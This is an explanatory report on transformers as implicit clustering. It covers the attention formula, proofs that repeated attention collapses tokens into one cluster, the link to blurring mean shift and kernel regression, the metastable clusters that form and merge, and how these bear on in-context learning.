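# Transformers as implicit clustering, and its relation to in-context learning

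## What attention, clustering and in-context learning are

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all large language models. It represents each piece of a text as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes into each list a weighted average of the others, with the most weight on those that resemble it. Statisticians have long used averages over similar points to sort data into groups and to estimate unknown values from known ones nearby. Some researchers therefore describe a transformer as a clustering procedure or as a search for near neighbours. They call the clustering implicit because it results from the network's design or training, without anyone having programmed it. Such descriptions might explain in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from a few examples in its input.

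### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input, the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In synthetic tasks for small models, a token can also be a whole example, such as the coordinates of a point. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that define a point in a space of many dimensions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and gave each token 512 numbers. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made in-context learning widely known, uses 12,288. The original transformer also adds a vector that encodes the token's position, because attention by itself ignores word order.

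The vectors then pass through the layers, of which GPT-3 has 96. The vector that represents a token after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Each layer applies two operations in turn, and Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, writes them, for token number $i$, as

$$x_i \mapsto x_i + \text{Attention}(X)_i, \qquad x_i \mapsto x_i + \text{MLP}(x_i)$$

Here $X$ stands for all the tokens of the prompt. The attention step gives each token information from other tokens. The second step, a small feed-forward network (MLP), transforms each token separately, so tokens influence one another only through attention.

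The plus signs are the residual connections. Each layer adds something to the old vector, so a hidden state is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer therefore moves a token by a step from where it was. To study clustering, one can then treat the layer number as time and the tokens as particles that attract one another, as Rigollet does.

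Normalisation keeps the numbers in a manageable range. The usual method takes the entries of one token's vector, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting vector always has length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries, so all tokens lie on a sphere and differ only in direction. (Real models then rescale the entries by learned factors.) Mathematicians simplify this by placing all tokens on a sphere of radius 1. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and on this sphere it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. In a space of many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so if most pairs of tokens have a dot product near 1, something has brought them together.

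After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for each possible next token. It produces every answer by repeating this step.

### The attention formula

To represent the word "it" in a sentence about a chicken that did not cross a road, a model needs information from "chicken" or from "road", depending on which of them "it" refers to. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use this example to introduce attention, which they describe as at heart a weighted sum of vectors. In Rigollet's notation the operation is

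$$\text{Attention}(X)_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\, V x_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\beta \langle Q x_i, K x_j\rangle)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(\beta \langle Q x_i, K x_k\rangle)}$$

The model learns the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ in training, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. To update token $i$, the model computes the query $Qx_i$ and takes its dot product with the key $Kx_j$ of every token $j$. It multiplies each of these scores by β and applies the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. The resulting weights are positive and add up to 1, and the model uses them to average the values $Vx_j$.

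The factor β sets how strongly attention favors tokens with higher scores. Suppose a token's scores against three others are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With β = 0, the scores have no effect and each of the three gets a third of the weight. With β = 1, the weights are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, which is still a broad average. With β = 10, they are 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003, so the attention output comes almost entirely from the closest match.

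Vaswani and colleagues set β to $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. They used 64 entries, so their β was 1/8. They scaled the scores down because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the dot product has variance $d_k$. They suspected that such large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely progresses. Although this β is fixed, training can still make attention sharper or more diffuse by changing the scale of $Q$, since doubling every entry of $Q$ has the same effect on the weights as doubling β. The β in the theoretical papers is best read as a stand-in for this overall sharpness.

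The formula leaves out two features of real models. First, each layer runs several copies of attention, called heads, in parallel, each with its own $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The original transformer had 8 per layer. Heads can therefore measure similarity differently, with one matching tokens by grammar and another by topic. Second, models that generate text use a causal mask, which restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it, so only the final token can draw on the whole prompt.

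### In-context learning

In-context learning means doing a new task from examples in the prompt, with the model's weights unchanged. A prompt for sorting film reviews might read:

> Review: The plot dragged and the jokes fell flat. Label: negative
>
> Review: I laughed from start to finish. Label: positive
>
> Review: Two hours of wooden acting. Label: negative
>
> Review: Warm, clever and very funny. Label:

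The first three reviews and their labels are demonstrations, and the fourth review is the test input. A capable model continues with "positive". Previously, an engineer would have trained the model further on thousands of labelled reviews, which changes its weights. With in-context learning, only the input text changes from one task to the next.

The term "in-context learning" spread after Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They compared prompts with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot) and with as many demonstrations as fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The demonstrations probably helped by making it clearer what kind of answer to give, since they could hardly have supplied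 the answers to unrelated trivia questions.

Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. Either could happen with the review prompt. A model trained on millions of film reviews may need the demonstrations only to see that the task is to judge sentiment. If "blue" and "green" replace "positive" and "negative", the model must also learn from the demonstrations which colour stands for praise, because nothing in the training text settles that. Researchers have proposed different accounts of how it might do so. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Bayesian inference, gradient descent, linear regression and meta-learning. Clustering and neighbour search are further candidates.

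### The classical methods

This report uses four standard statistical methods for comparison. K-means and mean shift sort data points into groups without labels. Nearest-neighbour prediction and kernel regression use labelled points to predict the label of a new one, without forming groups.

K-means divides points into k groups, where the user chooses k in advance. It starts with k initial centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The result can depend on the initial centres.

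Mean shift repeatedly moves each point towards the similarity-weighted average of the points around it. Points that end up at the same peak of density form a cluster, so the number of clusters depends on how wide a neighbourhood the average covers. In one variant, all the points move at once and each new average uses their new positions. Rigollet shows that a simplified form of attention coincides with this variant.

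Nearest-neighbour prediction gives the test input the label of the closest example, or the majority label of the K closest. It has no training phase beyond storing the examples. Its predictions depend on the measure of closeness and on K.

Kernel regression predicts a label as the average of all known labels, weighted by each example's similarity to the test input. The kernel is the function that turns distance into weight, and its bandwidth sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Attention performs the same calculation when its values are labels and its queries and keys have length 1 (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, 2026). The difference is that attention learns its measure of similarity, as *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out.

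The two predictive methods can give different predictions for the film reviews. Suppose that positive is 1 and negative is 0, and that the test review has similarity 0.9 to the positive demonstration and 0.5 and 0.1 to the negative ones. The nearest neighbour alone gives a positive prediction, but a majority vote among all three gives a negative one. Kernel regression with the softmax weights from above predicts 0.47 at β = 1, just below one half and so negative, and 0.98 at β = 10. The claim that a transformer "uses its nearest examples" is therefore vague unless it comes with the similarity measure and the sharpness β.

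### Three things called clustering

In the literature, the word "clustering" refers to three different phenomena, and readers who treat them as one will overestimate how much the papers agree.

Token clustering happens inside a single prompt. Each token in the prompt above, such as "plot", "dragged" or "jokes", has a vector that changes from layer to layer. If the directions of these vectors move closer together, the tokens are clustering. When all the vectors point in nearly the same direction and become indistinguishable, researchers call this collapse.

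Task clustering means that hidden states from different prompts group by task. For example, if fifty prompts ask for the sentiment of a review and fifty ask for the French translation of an English word, a model that clusters by task will give the last tokens of these prompts hidden states that form two groups, one per task, whatever the particular reviews and words are.

Label clustering means that inputs with the same label have similar hidden states. For example, a model might process a few hundred reviews, half favourable and half not. If the hidden states of the favourable reviews lie close to one another and apart from the rest, they already separate the labels, and even a crude method such as nearest-neighbour prediction will label the reviews well.

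Evidence for one of these kinds of clustering is not evidence for another, and is sometimes evidence against it. A complete collapse of the tokens in a prompt would wipe out label clustering among its demonstrations, since a positive review and a negative one would end up with the same direction. If the tokens settle into several groups instead, the groups might follow the labels, but they might just as easily follow grammar or position. A model processes each prompt separately, so attention never averages a token from one prompt with a token from another. A theorem that tokens attract one another within a prompt therefore does not predict task clustering. If two prompts about sentiment end up near each other, the cause must be what the prompts have in common and how the trained weights transform it. Task clustering does not imply label clustering either, because a model could represent the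 task as judging sentiment and still misclassify every review.

### Proofs, small models and pretrained models

Evidence on these questions comes from proofs about simplified models, experiments on small trained models, and measurements on pretrained models.

A proof can show with certainty that, under the equations it starts from, attention alone is enough to produce an effect, and how the effect depends on β or the number of tokens. Rigollet's basic model leaves out the feed-forward networks, multiple heads and learned matrices, and replaces the separate layers with continuous time. He calls his models deliberately simplified and argues that they keep the essential structure. That is reasonable for attention and normalisation, but it can't be settled by the proof, because any of the omitted parts might counteract the effect in a real network. Many of the theorems also describe the limit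 as time goes to infinity, whereas a real model stops after a fixed number of layers.

Researchers can also study small models that learn their weights through training. The researcher designs the task, knows what a correct solution looks like, and can inspect every weight or remove a component to see whether performance drops. Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks. They traced in-context learning in these models to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it. They found that these heads form only in models with at least two layers. Such results show what training produces in a given setting, but not whether a model with dozens of layers, trained on ordinary text, arrives at the same solution. Elhage and colleagues call the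 missing feed-forward networks a major weakness of their work.

Only measurements on pretrained models concern the systems that people use, but they are hard to interpret. According to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), Han and colleagues (2025) accurately reconstructed the predictions of large language models from their attention weights, as one would expect if the models performed something like kernel regression. But different procedures can give the same answers on the same inputs, so a good match does not rule out the others. Similarly, hidden states may form neat clusters that the model does not use. To find out whether it uses them, a researcher has to move a hidden state from one cluster to another, or switch off an attention head, and see whether the answer changes. That requires access to the model's internal vectors, which outsiders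 have only for models whose weights are public.

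## Proofs that repeated attention gathers tokens into one cluster

Each attention step moves a token towards the tokens that resemble it. Mathematicians have proved that in a simplified transformer, repeating this step for long enough makes the tokens of almost any prompt collapse to a single point.

### Tokens as points on a sphere

The model behind most of these proofs comes from Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*. It places n tokens on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, which stands in for normalisation. Layers become continuous time t, and the weights stay the same throughout. The query, key and value matrices all equal the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged, so the similarity of two tokens is simply their dot product. There is one attention head, no causal mask and no feed-forward network. Token $i$ then moves according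 to

$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\langle x_i, x_j\rangle}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\beta\langle x_i, x_k\rangle}}, \qquad P_x(y) = y - \langle x, y\rangle x$$

The dot over $x_i$ denotes its rate of change. The sum in the large brackets is the attention output, a weighted average of all tokens, including token $i$. Adding this average to $x_i$, as a residual connection does, would usually push the token off the sphere. The projection $P$ prevents this by removing the part of the average that points along $x_i$, which could only change the token's length, and keeping the perpendicular part, which turns the token.

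When two tokens are at an angle θ, each moves towards the other at speed $w \sin\theta$, where $w$ is its attention weight on the other token. At a right angle, $w$ is 0.27 for β = 1 and 0.007 for β = 5. The speed is zero when the tokens meet, and also when they are at exactly opposite points, because the pull has no sideways component there.

Some of these simplifications are minor. Geshkovski and colleagues state that their results also hold for separate layers. The learned rescaling that follows normalisation turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, but in ALBERT, a language model that reuses the same weights in every layer, the factors are nearly equal (mean 0.44, standard deviation 0.008), so the ellipsoid is close to a sphere. Fixing the three learned matrices is a much stronger assumption.

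### The single-cluster theorem

The main theorem holds for any number of tokens, any β ≥ 0 and any dimension d ≥ 3. For almost every starting arrangement, all the tokens converge to a single point $x^*$ as time goes to infinity. The exceptions have probability zero if the tokens start at random positions. Examples include two tokens at opposite points and four tokens at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which never move because the pulls on each token cancel out. These arrangements are unstable, so after a typical small displacement the tokens converge to one point.

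The result predates the transformer and comes from work by Markdahl, Thunberg and Goncalves (2016), *Almost global consensus on the n-sphere*, on how networked agents, each with a state on a sphere, can come to agree on one state. Geshkovski and colleagues at first proved the transformer version only for very small and very large β, and learned of the earlier theorem after releasing their paper. Criscitiello, Rebjock and colleagues (2024) then gave a short separate proof for any β in *Synchronization on circles and spheres with nonlinear interactions*.

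The proof treats the movement of the tokens as a climb. It assigns to each arrangement a number, the interaction energy:

$$E_\beta = \frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j} \exp\!\big(\beta\,\langle x_i, x_j\rangle\big)$$

Each pair of tokens contributes more the closer together the two are, so the energy is highest when all tokens coincide. Differentiating it and inserting the equation of motion gives

$$\frac{dE_\beta}{dt} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i\,\|\dot{x}_i\|^2, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\beta\langle x_i, x_k\rangle}$$

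Every term on the right is positive or zero, so the energy rises until all tokens have stopped.

Rising energy alone does not prove collapse, because the tokens might circle forever or get stuck on a lower peak. A theorem by Łojasiewicz rules out endless circling, since a climb that follows the gradient of a function this smooth always settles at a single stationary point, where the slope is zero. To rule out lower peaks, it is enough to show that every stationary point except full collapse is a saddle, where the energy curves upwards in at least one direction. A standard result on dynamical systems then implies that the starting positions that lead to a saddle have zero volume, so the tokens collapse from almost every starting position.

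To find the upward direction, Criscitiello and colleagues push all tokens the same way at once. They draw a random vector from a normal distribution and move every token along the part of it that is tangent to the sphere. Writing $c_{ij}$ for the dot product of tokens $i$ and $j$, one can work out that at a stationary point the second derivative of the energy along this push is, on average, at least

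$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta c_{ij}}\,(1 - c_{ij})(d - 2 - c_{ij})$$

A dot product never exceeds 1, so if d is 3 or more, both brackets are positive for any two tokens that do not coincide. The average is then positive unless all tokens are in one place. When the average is positive, the energy curves upwards along at least one push, so the point is a saddle.

The formula also shows why the theorem requires at least three dimensions. On a circle, where d = 2, the second bracket is $-c_{ij}$, which is negative for tokens less than a right angle apart, so the argument fails. No proof could cover every increasing, convex attraction rule on the circle, because Criscitiello and colleagues constructed one under which five or more tokens can get stuck without collapsing. For the exponential rule of attention, they proved collapse on the circle up to β = 1, and Polyanskiy, Rigollet and Yao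 later extended this to all positive β.

Dividing by the softmax denominator $Z_i$ changes each token's speed separately, so the equation of motion does not follow the ordinary gradient of the energy. Geshkovski and colleagues measure distances differently for each token, which makes the equation an exact gradient ascent. The proof still applies because this change does not move the stationary points, and saddles remain saddles.

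The argument depends on the number of tokens being finite. Mathematicians also study the limit of infinitely many tokens, where the tokens are described by a distribution over the sphere. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a single point is still the only kind of local maximum in this limit. But it also gives an example on the circle in which, according to Rigollet, the distribution may converge to several clusters if β is large.

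### How fast tokens in one hemisphere converge

The theorem does not establish how long the collapse takes. No single rate can hold for all starting positions, because tokens that pass near a saddle may stay there for a long time. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) identifies these metastable saddles as the obstacle to a uniform bound.

A rate is available if all tokens start in one open hemisphere, meaning that some direction $u$ has a positive dot product with every token. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that there are then positive constants C and λ with

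$$\|x_i(t) - x^*\| \le C e^{-\lambda t}$$

for every token and all times. The distance to the meeting point thus shrinks at least exponentially.

The proof follows the token nearest the edge of the hemisphere, which is the token $i$ with the smallest dot product with $u$. That dot product changes at the rate

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\big(\langle x_j, u\rangle - \langle x_i, x_j\rangle\langle x_i, u\rangle\big)$$

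No term in this sum can be negative, because $\langle x_j, u\rangle$ is at least as large as $\langle x_i, u\rangle$ and $\langle x_i, x_j\rangle$ is at most 1. The outermost token therefore never moves outwards, and the cap containing the tokens never grows.

This argument uses no property of the attention weights except that they are positive, so the result holds for any query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is the identity. In this respect it is more general than the main theorem, whose proof depends on the energy.

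The hemisphere condition is easy to meet in many dimensions. If the token vectors are linearly independent, some vector $u$ has a dot product of 1 with each of them. Random token vectors are almost surely independent when they don't outnumber the dimensions, and GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 dimensions. Once tokens outnumber dimensions, the probability that they share a hemisphere falls quickly. By Wendel's formula, the probability for 32 random tokens is 1/2 in 16 dimensions and about one in 4.3 million in 3 dimensions.

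However, the guaranteed rate is very low. Once all tokens are within 60 degrees of the meeting point, the proof shows that the gap between 1 and the smallest dot product with $x^*$ closes at a rate of at least $1/(2n e^{2\beta})$. For 32 tokens, this bound is about 0.002 at β = 1 and less than $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$ at β = 9. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual rate can be far higher, as the equal-angle case below shows.

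### Why the equation is a form of mean shift

In *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering*, Carreira-Perpiñán (2015) calls the variant in which all the points move at once "blurring mean shift". Attention resembles this variant because each layer works on hidden states that the previous layer has already moved.

With a Gaussian kernel, one round of blurring mean shift replaces each point by the average

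$$m(x_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp\!\big(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}$$

where the bandwidth σ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts. These weights depend on distances, while attention weights depend on dot products. On a sphere of radius 1 the two are interchangeable, since

$$\|x_i - x_j\|^2 = \|x_i\|^2 + \|x_j\|^2 - 2\langle x_i, x_j\rangle = 2 - 2\langle x_i, x_j\rangle$$

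Substituting this into the kernel gives

$$\exp\!\big(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\big) = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\,e^{\langle x_i, x_j\rangle/\sigma^2}$$

The factor $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ is the same for every pair, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator of $p_{ij}$. This leaves the softmax of the dot products with $\beta = 1/\sigma^2$, so the mean-shift weights $p_{ij}$ equal the attention weights $w_{ij}$.

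Mean shift moves a point all the way to the average, which lies inside the sphere, whereas the transformer model takes an infinitely small step and stays on the surface. Applying the projection $P_{x_i}$ to the mean-shift vector $m(x_i) - x_i$ removes the second term, because $x_i$ is perpendicular to the sphere's surface at that point. This leaves $P_{x_i}(m(x_i))$, the velocity in the equation of motion. The model is therefore blurring mean shift in continuous time, confined to a sphere.

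The same velocity also points up the slope of a density. Placing a Gaussian bump on each token and adding the bumps gives a kernel density estimate, $\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j e^{-\beta\|x - x_j\|^2/2}$ up to a constant factor. The gradient of its logarithm along the sphere, at the position of token $i$, is

$$\nabla \log \hat{p}(x_i) = \beta\, P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,x_j\Big)$$

This is β times the token's velocity. Rigollet leaves out the factor β, and so does *On the number of modes of Gaussian kernel density estimators* (Geshkovski, Rigollet and Sun, 2024), but for a fixed β this only changes the unit of time. The sharpness β is thus also the inverse square of a bandwidth. At β = 1 the bandwidth equals the radius of the sphere, so nearly the whole prompt influences each token. At β = 9 it is a third of the radius, and distant tokens have little influence.

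Computer-vision researchers drew the same connection. *FLSL* (2023), a paper on training image models without labels, describes self-attention as a generalised mean shift.

Carreira-Perpiñán reports that Gaussian blurring mean shift, like repeated attention in the single-cluster theorem, ends with all points in one place, for any data set and any bandwidth. Before that, the points quickly form tight clusters, which then approach one another slowly. Users of the algorithm want these intermediate clusters, so they stop it once the clusters form, before they merge.

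### Thirty-two tokens at equal angles

If all tokens start at right angles to one another, the whole system reduces to a single number, the dot product ρ between any two tokens. By symmetry, all pairs share the same ρ as the tokens move. It starts at 0 and reaches 1 at full collapse.

To find how ρ changes, take two tokens $i$ and $k$. Token $i$ gives each other token the weight $w = e^{\beta\rho}/(e^\beta + (n-1)e^{\beta\rho})$. Its pull towards $k$ itself raises their dot product by $w(1 - \rho^2)$ per unit of time, and its pull towards each of the other $n - 2$ tokens raises it by $w(\rho - \rho^2)$. Token $k$ moves in the same way, which doubles the total. Geshkovski and colleagues thus obtain

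$$\dot{\rho} = \frac{2e^{\beta\rho}(1 - \rho)\big((n-1)\rho + 1\big)}{e^{\beta} + (n-1)e^{\beta\rho}}$$

For n = 32 and ρ = 0, the initial rate is $2/(e^\beta + 31)$. The table lists this rate for three values of β and the share of attention that a token initially gives itself. Integrating the equation gives the times at which ρ reaches 0.5 and 0.999.

| β | Initial weight on itself | Initial rate | Time to ρ = 0.5 | Time to ρ = 0.999 |
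|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.059 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.011 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 99.6% | 0.00025 | 175 | 179 |

Raising β from 1 to 9 makes the start about 240 times slower but hardly changes the final approach. When ρ is close to 1, the equation simplifies to $\dot{\rho} \approx 2(1 - \rho)$, so the gap $1 - \rho$ shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ whatever β is. At β = 9, the tokens take 175 units of time to get halfway and about 4 more to finish.

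The delay arises because a token is always its own best match in this model. Its dot product is 1 with itself and initially 0 with the others. Sharp attention puts nearly all the weight on the best match, leaving less than half a percent for the other 31 tokens combined. As the tokens move closer together, that share rises, which pulls them together faster. A trained model need not behave this way, since its query and key matrices can make a token attend mostly to others.

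Comparing these times with a real network requires knowing how much time a layer represents. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), an earlier paper by the same four mathematicians on a model without normalisation, equates a layer with one unit of time. By this rough measure, GPT-3's 96 layers would be more than enough for collapse at β = 1 or β = 5. But at β = 9, the tokens would leave the last layer with a dot product below 0.05, almost as far apart as they started.

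Random vectors are rarely at exact right angles, but in many dimensions they come close. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that the dot products of random tokens then follow the equal-angle curve with a probability of at least $1 - 2n^2 d^{-1/64}$. For 32 tokens, this bound is above zero only if the dimension exceeds about $10^{212}$, so it guarantees nothing for any practical network. They also simulated 1,024 random starts of 32 tokens for each setting and recorded how often two tokens reached a dot product of 0.999. The time of collapse varied widely between starts in 8 dimensions, but in 1,024 dimensions the switch from separate to collapsed tokens was sharp and close to the predicted time.

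### Other matrices, and what the proofs omit

If the value matrix is minus the identity, the result reverses: the tokens repel one another and the energy falls instead of rising. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* studies tokens without normalisation. They typically run off to infinity, but after suitable rescaling they form a pattern that depends on the value matrix. If the value matrix is the identity, they gather at the corners of a polytope, a many-sided solid. If it stretches one direction more than any other, and the query and key matrices meet a certain condition, they settle on at most three parallel planes. The paper describes this second case as much closer to the matrices that models learn.

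For the normalised model with arbitrary matrices, Geshkovski and colleagues have simulations but no general proof. With 32 tokens in 128 dimensions and random query, key and value matrices, they again saw sharp transitions to a single cluster, but in some settings several clusters lasted for a long time. More recent work shows that a single cluster is not inevitable. According to *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026), separate clusters can be stable under a causal mask with other weight matrices. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) finds many clustered resting states when tokens do not attend to themselves and the number of tokens grows with the dimension. None of these theorems covers feed-forward networks, which Geshkovski and colleagues say are beyond their current methods.

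The larger omission for in-context learning is that the theorems involve no labels, task or training. In the prompt with film reviews, the word "negative" is a label and "jokes" is part of an input, but in the model both are points that attract their neighbours. Shuffling the tokens shuffles the result in the same way. The energy measures how close the tokens are to one another, and a wrong label does not lower it.

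Setting all three matrices to the identity also means that attention can't compare one set of vectors and average another, which it would need to do to predict from examples. Kernel regression, for instance, compares inputs to decide how much weight each label gets in the average. In the sphere model, the same vectors are both compared and averaged, so attention can only make a token more like the tokens it already resembles.

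Geshkovski and colleagues suggest interpreting the final arrangement of tokens as a probability distribution over the next token, so that a few clusters would correspond to a few likely continuations. They acknowledge that a single cluster would allow no variety, which contradicts how language models behave, and they propose the long-lived intermediate clusters as a possible explanation. Even then, the interpretation fits models such as GPT-3 poorly, because these compute the next-token probabilities from the final token's hidden state alone. The other tokens affect the prediction only through information that attention has already moved into that state.

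## Proofs about how long several clusters survive

In the sphere model, the tokens of almost any prompt eventually merge into a single cluster. But a language model has a fixed number of layers, and its answer depends on where the tokens are after the last one. If several clusters form early and take thousands of layers to merge, they will still be separate at the end of a 96-layer model. An arrangement that lasts very long but isn't final is called a metastable state.

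Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that the sphere model has metastable states whose lifetime grows exponentially with the sharpness β. Later papers estimate the number of clusters and study other matrices, masks and kinds of normalisation. In some of these variants, the clusters never merge.

### Groups that tighten and then stay apart

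The theorem starts from n tokens that already form k groups. Each group lies in a small cap of the sphere, in which every token has a dot product of at least 1 − ε with the cap's centre. Let α be the largest dot product between points in different caps, after widening each cap to 2ε to leave some room for movement. The groups count as separated if

$$1 - \alpha - 8\varepsilon - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{2n^2}{\varepsilon} > 0$$

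The caps must therefore be small compared with the gaps between them, and β must be large enough for the number of tokens. Under this condition there are two times, $T_1 < T_2$. Until $T_2$, no token leaves its widened cap. Between $T_1$ and $T_2$, the squared distance between two tokens of the same group is at most $2e^{-\lambda\beta}$, where λ is a positive constant somewhat below 1 − α. The two times satisfy

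$$T_1 \le 2n\,e^{8\varepsilon\beta} + \frac{e\,n\,\lambda\,\beta^2}{\beta - 1}, \qquad T_2 \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}$$

Rigollet summarises this as tightening in a time of order β, followed by a period whose length is exponential in β. The order-β time requires narrow caps. If ε is at most about 1/β, the exponential in the bound on $T_1$ stays constant and the second term grows like β. With wider caps, the bound on $T_1$ is itself exponential in β, although Geshkovski and colleagues believe a sharper proof could improve it.

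With 32 tokens, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.2, the separation condition requires β to be above about 17. At β = 20 and λ = 0.3, the groups tighten by time 870 and stay apart until at least time 2,800. At β = 30, these times are about 1,500 and 8.3 million. If one layer counts as one unit of time, the theorem guarantees that the groups stay apart through GPT-3's 96 layers, but not that they tighten by then.

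Actual tightening can be much faster. In a simulation with five tokens on a circle and β = 4, two groups had each shrunk almost to a single point by time 9, and they stayed apart until about time 356. A 96-layer model would stop well within that interval.

The theorem shows that separate groups persist, but it doesn't show that they arise. Random tokens in very many dimensions meet the separation condition only because each token is a group of its own. They stay near their starting positions for an exponentially long time, so no larger groups form during that time. On a circle, the probability that random tokens meet the condition falls exponentially with their number, yet simulations still show long-lived clusters there. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and finding the right one is an open problem.

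### Why the clusters merge so slowly

The clusters last a long time because the softmax gives tokens in other groups very little weight. A token's dot product with itself is 1, so the denominator of its attention weights is at least $e^{\beta}$. A token in another group contributes at most $e^{\alpha\beta}$ to the numerator, so its weight is at most $e^{-(1-\alpha)\beta}$, or about one ten-millionth in the example with α = 0.2 and β = 20. Together, the tokens in other groups can move a token outwards at a speed of at most $n e^{-(1-\alpha)\beta}$, and the tokens in its own group never move the outermost member further out. To leave its widened cap, a token must cover a distance of ε at no more than this speed, which gives the bound on $T_2$.

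In terms of the interaction energy, which rises until all tokens coincide, a metastable state is an almost flat region. Each pair of tokens contributes to the slope in proportion to

$$\|x_i - x_j\|\,e^{-\beta\|x_i - x_j\|^2/2}$$

The first factor vanishes when the two tokens coincide, and the second is exponentially small when they are far apart. The energy therefore has almost no slope at an arrangement of tight, distant clusters. Otto and Reznikoff proved a general result about such flat regions. If the slope is at most δ on some set of arrangements, and the energy rises steeply enough towards that set from outside, the system quickly enters the set and stays near it for a time of order 1/δ. Geshkovski and colleagues verified these conditions for tokens on a circle.

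The behaviour after $T_2$ is clearest for very large β. Rigollet presents a theorem by Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi for tokens that start in a finite number of clusters with one closest pair. If the centres of that pair have dot product c, the two clusters merge on a time scale of $e^{\beta(1-c)}$, and in the limit of infinite β all the other clusters stay still while they do. At β = 20, the time scale is about 22,000 for a pair with c = 0.5 and about 1.2 million for a pair with c = 0.3. The energy therefore stays level for long periods and jumps at each merger.

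### How many clusters form

Each token moves uphill on a density estimate with bandwidth $1/\sqrt{\beta}$, so the tokens first gather at nearby peaks, and the number of initial clusters should equal the number of peaks. Peaks much closer together than one bandwidth merge, so an interval of fixed length has room for about $\sqrt{\beta}$ peaks.

Geshkovski and colleagues proved a precise version for density estimators built from points drawn from a normal distribution on a line. The expected number of peaks is of order $\sqrt{\beta\log\beta}$ as n and β go to infinity, provided that β lies between $n^c$ and $n^{2-c}$ for some small positive constant c. The upper limit is natural because neighbouring points are typically about 1/n apart. If β exceeds n², the bandwidth is smaller than that distance, and most points form their own peaks.

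The extra logarithm comes from the position of the peaks. Near the centre, the points are so dense that their bumps merge into one broad peak. Far out in the tails, there are too few points to matter. Almost all peaks lie in two belts in between, at distances t from the centre with

$$2\log n - 3\log\beta \;\le\; t^2 \;\le\; 2\log n - \log\beta$$

The belts have a width of order $\sqrt{\log\beta}$ and contain about $\sqrt{\beta}$ peaks per unit of length. For 10,000 points and β = 100, they run from about 2.1 to 3.7 standard deviations from the centre. About 97% of the points lie closer in and would join the single central cluster. A prompt can therefore form many clusters without dividing into many sizeable groups.

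Tokens spread evenly on a circle have no thin tails, and the estimated number of clusters is $\sqrt{\beta}$. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi derived this estimate in the limit of infinitely many tokens by following how small deviations from an even spread grow into a regular pattern of clusters. Simulations with β = 81 and 200 or 1,000 tokens gave numbers of this order. Neither method yet gives a cluster count for the hundreds or thousands of dimensions in a language model.

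### Where normalisation takes place

The sphere model normalises each token after the attention step, as the original transformer does (Post-LN). GPT and LLaMA models instead normalise the copy of each token that enters attention, so the token itself can grow longer (Pre-LN). In both cases the later computation depends only on the token's direction, but in a Pre-LN model the direction turns more slowly as the token grows. A token of length r turns at 1/r times its speed in the sphere model.

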